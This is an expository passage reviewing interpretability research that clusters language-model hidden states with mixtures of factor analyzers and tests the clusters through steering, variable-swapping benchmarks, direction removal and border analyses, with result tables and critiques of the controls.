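Shafran and colleagues used two interventions with their mixtures of factor analyzers. One moves the hidden state x part of the way to a region's centroid μ, and the other adds an offset along the region's local directions, the columns of W:

$$f_\mu(x)=(1-\alpha)x+\alpha\mu,\qquad f_W(x)=x+Wv$$

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the hidden state moves, and v sets the offset. Interventions with sparse autoencoders are normally additive too. They add α times one latent's direction to the hidden state.

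Moving the recipe token at (3, 0) halfway to the English contract centroid at (0, 2) puts it at (1.5, 1), which makes it more legal but halves its French component. Adding the legal direction (0, 1) instead puts it at (3, 1), with its French component unchanged. In general, moving two hidden states a fraction α of the way to the same centroid multiplies the difference between them by 1 − α, while adding the same vector to both preserves it.

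At the last layer, the effect of moving towards a centroid follows from the equation for next-word scores. If $p_x$ and $p_\mu$ are the model's predictions from the original hidden state and from the centroid, the new prediction p satisfies

$$\frac{p(v)}{p(w)}=\left(\frac{p_x(v)}{p_x(w)}\right)^{1-\alpha}\left(\frac{p_\mu(v)}{p_\mu(w)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

If the original hidden state makes "dog" 9 times as likely as "League", and the centroid makes "League" 81 times as likely as "dog", then the point halfway between them makes "League" 3 times as likely as "dog". This calculation doesn't work at earlier layers, because the later layers transform the changed hidden state in complicated ways.

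Two examples come from the informal experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that also included the decoy test. The researcher replaced the hidden state of a prompt's last token at layer 20 with one that pointed in a centroid's direction and was as far from the data's mean as the original. One prompt ended in the code "import java", and the cluster mostly contained the token "org" from similar lines of code. The model normally continued with the name of a Java library, but after the change it continued with names that follow "org", such as "jboss". The other prompt stopped mid-sentence at "was", and the cluster contained sentence-ending full stops. After the change, the model started a new sentence with a capital letter.

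These are good illustrations, but there are only two, and neither has a control. Copying in the hidden state of a single "org" from another program might have worked just as well, without any clustering.

### Finding the variables the model uses

Shafran and colleagues ran a more systematic test with two sets of tasks from a public benchmark. One set, RAVEL, contains questions about a place's continent, country or language, and the variable is whichever of these the question is about. The other contains multiple-choice questions, where the variable is the position of the correct option. In both, a method has to find the part of a hidden state that represents the variable. Shafran and colleagues then replaced this part with the corresponding part from another prompt and checked whether the model answered as if the variable had changed.

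They compared their mixtures with four other methods. PCA and sparse autoencoders find their directions without labels. Desiderata-based masking (DBM) uses training examples to learn which components to replace and which to leave alone. Distributed alignment search (DAS) also learns from examples, but it can choose any directions in the space. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Model and variable | PCA | Sparse autoencoder | Mixture | DBM | DAS |
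|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, option position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
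| Llama-3.1-8B, option position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The mixture beats the sparse autoencoder on all eight tasks and DBM on five. DAS beats the mixture on six, including option position, where it does far better.

The comparison with sparse autoencoders isn't quite fair. Shafran and colleagues fitted small new mixtures to the tasks' own training data, with 25 or 50 regions for RAVEL and 100 or 250 for multiple choice, and reported the best settings. The autoencoders were large, public, and trained on general text. The mixtures also needed some supervision, because a learned DBM-style mask selected which of their components to replace. So the results show that a mixture can isolate these variables, but not that a mixture fitted to general text would have a region for them.

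In Gemma-2-2B, using centroids alone left the RAVEL scores almost unchanged but cut the score for option position from 80% to 39%. A place's continent therefore seems to depend on which region its hidden state is in, whereas an answer's position depends on where the hidden state lies within a region.

However, Shafran and colleagues also fitted a single factor analysis, which has one centre and one set of directions for all the data and therefore no clusters. It matched the full mixture on RAVEL. Centroids are enough to change the continent but aren't necessary, so the RAVEL scores are weak evidence that the model divides places into regions.

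On multiple choice, the single factor analysis scored only 35% on both models, while the mixture scored 80% on Gemma-2-2B and 71% on Llama-3.1-8B. Shafran and colleagues take this as support for local structure. But they gave the single factor analysis only 25 or 50 directions, as many as one region of the mixture, while the whole mixture had at least 2,500. PCA has no regions either, and it scored 78% on Gemma, close to the mixture, and 74% on Llama, better than the mixture. The single factor analysis may therefore have failed because it had too few directions.

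The results also depended heavily on the layer. In Gemma-2-2B, the mixture's score for option position was 36% at layer 16, 80% at layer 17 and 69% at layer 18. The other methods also improved sharply at layer 17, so this information probably becomes available in the model there. Someone who tested only layer 16 would have wrongly concluded that the mixture had failed.

### Steering with centroids

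Steering means changing hidden states to make a model write about a chosen concept. For this test, Shafran and colleagues used their large mixtures of general text. They gave the model the opening "I think that", moved the hidden state towards a centroid and let the model continue for up to 50 tokens. They tried about 15 strengths and sampled eight continuations at each. GPT-4o-mini rated how well each continuation matched the region's description and how fluent it was, both from 0 to 2. The final score is the harmonic mean of the concept score C and the fluency score F:

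$$S=\frac{2CF}{C+F}$$

The harmonic mean is low when either score is low. A continuation that repeats "thriller thriller thriller" might get C = 2 and F = 0, which gives S = 0.

For each method, they tested 250 randomly chosen centroids or latents per layer and kept the best strength for each. They compared the centroids with sparse autoencoders and with the difference of means, which uses labelled examples. The centroids roughly doubled the median score on Gemma-2-2B and raised it by about a third overall on Llama-3.1-8B, where weak results at layer 8 lowered the average. Mixtures with more regions didn't consistently steer better.

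Prompting the model to discuss the concept beat all of these, and so did ReFT-r1, a supervised method that trains one direction both to detect a concept and to steer the model towards it. The unsupervised centroids narrow the gap to these two methods but don't close it.

The centroids' advantage over the autoencoders came from higher concept scores, although the centroids' continuations were slightly less fluent on average. Part of this advantage may come from the choice of concepts, because each method produced its own, and "film genres" is probably an easier target than a single phrase. Some latents may also detect something in the input without having much effect on the output. A fairer test would give every method the same list of concepts.

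The type of intervention matters too. In a smaller test at layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, Shafran and colleagues tried both interventions on 100 centroids and 100 latents:

| Unit | Moving towards it | Adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Centroid, mixture with 32,000 regions | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Sparse autoencoder latent | 0.18 | 0.20 |

Centroids work better as destinations and latents slightly better as directions. All the scores are low on a scale that goes up to 2. The gap between the best result for each method, 0.24 and 0.20, is small compared with the standard deviation of individual scores (about 0.2), so chance could explain it in a sample of this size.

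Adding a centroid may work badly because hidden states share a large common component. Suppose this component adds 10 to every coordinate. The recipe token is then at (13, 10) and the legal centroid at (10, 12). Moving the token halfway to the centroid gives (11.5, 11), a plausible hidden state, while adding the centroid gives (23, 22), far from all the data. Subtracting the overall mean from the centroid before adding it would avoid this problem. If this worked as well as moving the token towards the centroid, the centroid's direction from the mean would matter more than its exact position. Shafran and colleagues don't report this test.

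Shafran and colleagues did steer with local directions, and these usually promoted a narrower topic within the region's theme. For example, in a region of Llama-3.1-8B about superheroes, one direction promoted "Superman" and "Clark", and another promoted "Warner" and "films". They note that steering often worked even when the hidden state started outside the region. This favours the view that hidden states are sums of features. If a local direction means much the same everywhere, it is a global direction that the mixture happened to learn in one region.

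### An outside test on whole categories

MAxBench, the benchmark by Appapogu and colleagues, provides an independent test of mixtures. It measures whether a method can represent a category with many members, not just a single topic. The categories are animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days of the week and years. A good representation of "animals" should make the model mention animals every time and vary which ones it mentions.

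Appapogu and colleagues drew 30 random points from each method's representation of a category and moved the model's hidden state towards each point while it answered five ordinary prompts. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, being fluent and following the instruction. A fourth score, also from 0 to 2, measured diversity by how evenly the answers covered the category's members and subcategories. The MAxBench score is the harmonic mean of these four scores.

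They trained mixtures with 9,000 regions on general text. For each category, they used labelled examples to select the region that had the most responsibility for the category relative to other text, then sampled from that region. Five other methods used hidden states collected specifically for the category. These methods were centred on the average of those states and differed in how they chose directions around it. A baseline also started from this average but scattered its points in random directions.

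| Source of the points | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen-3.5-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category-specific subspaces | 1.54–1.59 | 1.22–1.26 | 1.17–1.23 | 1.35–1.45 |
| Mixture, one region | 1.40 | 1.30 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Random points around the category's average | 1.39 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| None (prompting only) | 0.98 | 1.61 | 1.71 | 1.75 |

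On Gemma-3-1B, the mixture did much better than the sparse autoencoder but worse than every category-specific subspace. The random points nearly matched the mixture, which made the model mention the category more reliably but produced less variety. For this model, being in the right area seems to matter more than the region's shape. In line with this, the category-specific methods did much better in all four models when centred on the category's average than when centred on zero.

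The near-tie doesn't extend to the other models, where the random points score 0.31 to 0.63 and the mixture scores 0.84 to 1.30. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3.5-4B, the random points mostly produced broken text, which suggests they lay outside the part of the space the model normally uses. A region's local directions are therefore useful at least for staying within it. But the sparse autoencoder beats the mixture on Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-8B, so the advantage Shafran and colleagues found doesn't hold for every model and task.

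The results for single categories vary even more. On days of the week, the mixture scored 1.34 to 1.55 on three models but only 0.32 on Llama-3.1-8B. Llama clearly represents the days in some form, because the category-specific subspaces scored at least 1.75 and a curve fitted through the average for each day scored 1.71. Appapogu and colleagues don't explain the mixture's low score. Perhaps the days were spread over several regions, so no single region could represent them all. This would fit Shafran and colleagues' finding that a concept often takes up several neighbouring regions, and sampling from several regions at once could test it.

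The mixture did unusually well on one measure from Appapogu and colleagues, the number of times the answers mentioned members of a category that weren't in the labelled examples. For animals on Llama-3.1-8B, it produced 64 such mentions, compared with 22 to 26 for the category-specific subspaces. Some regions therefore cover a category more broadly than the examples used to select them. For countries on the same model, however, the mixture produced only four.

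These scores come from a single layer in each model and from a language model acting as judge. The category-specific methods also had an advantage because their data came from the token just before the category word, where the model was about to predict that word, while the mixtures learned from every token in ordinary text.

### Removing a direction

Researchers can also remove part of a hidden state and see what stops working. Garg and colleagues did this with their codebook, with hierarchical clustering and with sparse autoencoders. As in their word-cloud study, they started from the cluster of the token that mattered most to the model's prediction. They then removed the centroid's direction from the vector for the whole text. If u is that direction scaled to length 1, the new vector is

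$$x'=x-(u\cdot x)\,u$$

The codebook caused the largest fall in accuracy in five of twelve combinations of model and data set, and hierarchical clustering did in three. The autoencoders had almost no effect on Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-3B. As a control, Garg and colleagues removed the direction of a different codebook entry that was also in use. Accuracy fell less in eight of nine cases, so the effect depends on choosing the right entry.

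However, the test measures the accuracy of a separately trained probe, not of the model's own output. It therefore shows that the direction matters for reading the label from the text's vector, but not that the model uses it. The largest effect was on film reviews with RoBERTa, where removing the codebook direction reduced the probe's accuracy from about 87% to 6%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the removal moved most reviews to the wrong side of the probe's boundary rather than erasing the sentiment. Reversing the probe's answers would make them right about 94% of the time.

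### Location or border

Steering could succeed even if the clusters aren't real. The model's output depends on its hidden state, so moving a hidden state close to those from a certain kind of input should make the model continue as it does for that kind of input. This should work almost anywhere that hidden states normally occur, whether or not a cluster is centred there.

Steering with a centroid can show that a location is meaningful without showing that the cluster's border is. If the circle of hues is cut into three equal arcs, moving a hidden state towards the centroid of one arc should make the model mention the hues in that arc. If all three cuts are then rotated by 40 degrees, the new centroids should steer just as well, towards slightly different ranges of hues. Both sets of clusters would pass the test, although their borders differ and neither set comes from the model.

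A useful control would be to steer towards the averages of groups formed around random fixed centres, the same groups that would make a good control for readability. These averages should have descriptions written in the same way as those for the real centroids, and the steering moves should be the same length. If they steered as well as the real centroids, the steering results would not be evidence for the borders that k-means or a mixture model had found.

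Appapogu and colleagues ran a related control with a made-up category of unrelated nouns, such as "bird", "door" and "computer". On Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.1-8B, the made-up category scored low with few directions and higher as they added more, as expected for words with little in common. But on Gemma-3-27B, and for some methods on Qwen-3.5-4B, certain real categories scored lower than the unrelated nouns. A good score on this benchmark therefore doesn't guarantee that the words form a natural group in the model. The nouns weren't neighbours in the space, however, so the control doesn't test borders.

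Testing whether the model uses the borders between clusters requires comparing moves of equal length within clusters and across them. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) offers a method that such a test could follow. The researchers took the hidden states of two prompts after the first layer, moved step by step from one to the other, and measured how the output changed. In trained models, the output barely changed over long stretches and then changed sharply at a boundary. Models with random weights had no such stable regions, and the boundaries were sharper in larger models and after more training. Dissimilar prompts lay in different regions, so the boundaries seemed to follow differences in meaning.

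This is some of the best evidence that a model can have borders of its own. The researchers found them from the model's output, without a clustering algorithm, so they can be used to check clusters. Suppose that position t runs from 0 to 1 between two hidden states, and that the probability of some continuation is

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-20(t-0.5)}}$$

Moving from 0.4 to 0.6 raises the probability by 0.76, while moving from 0.1 to 0.3 raises it by only 0.02. If a clustering algorithm puts its border at 0.5, moves across the border have much larger effects than moves of the same length within a cluster. If it puts the border at 0.3, moving across it from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the probability by 0.12, less than the 0.76 from moving between 0.4 and 0.6 within one cluster. If the probability instead rises evenly from 0 to 1, every move of this length raises it by 0.2, so no border is better than any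 other.

To apply this to real clusters, a researcher would take many pairs of hidden states, all the same distance apart, with some pairs within one cluster and others across two neighbouring clusters. They would then compare how much the model's output changes between the two states in each kind of pair. Repeating the comparison with a partition around random centres would show how much of the difference to expect from arbitrary borders. The direction from one state to the other should also be similar for both kinds of pair, because the model may be more sensitive to some directions than to others.

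Nobody seems to have published this test for k-means clusters or mixtures, and the existing evidence suggests the result would depend on the concept. When Bhalla and colleagues moved hidden states from Wednesday to Thursday, the probabilities changed smoothly, without an obvious border. Mixture regions also don't always behave like stable regions. Moving within a stable region barely affects the output, but the local directions in the "National" region promoted quite different words, and the position of the correct option depended on more than the centroid. These experiments used later layers than the work on stable regions, so a direct comparison would have to find the model's own boundaries and the clusters at the same layer.
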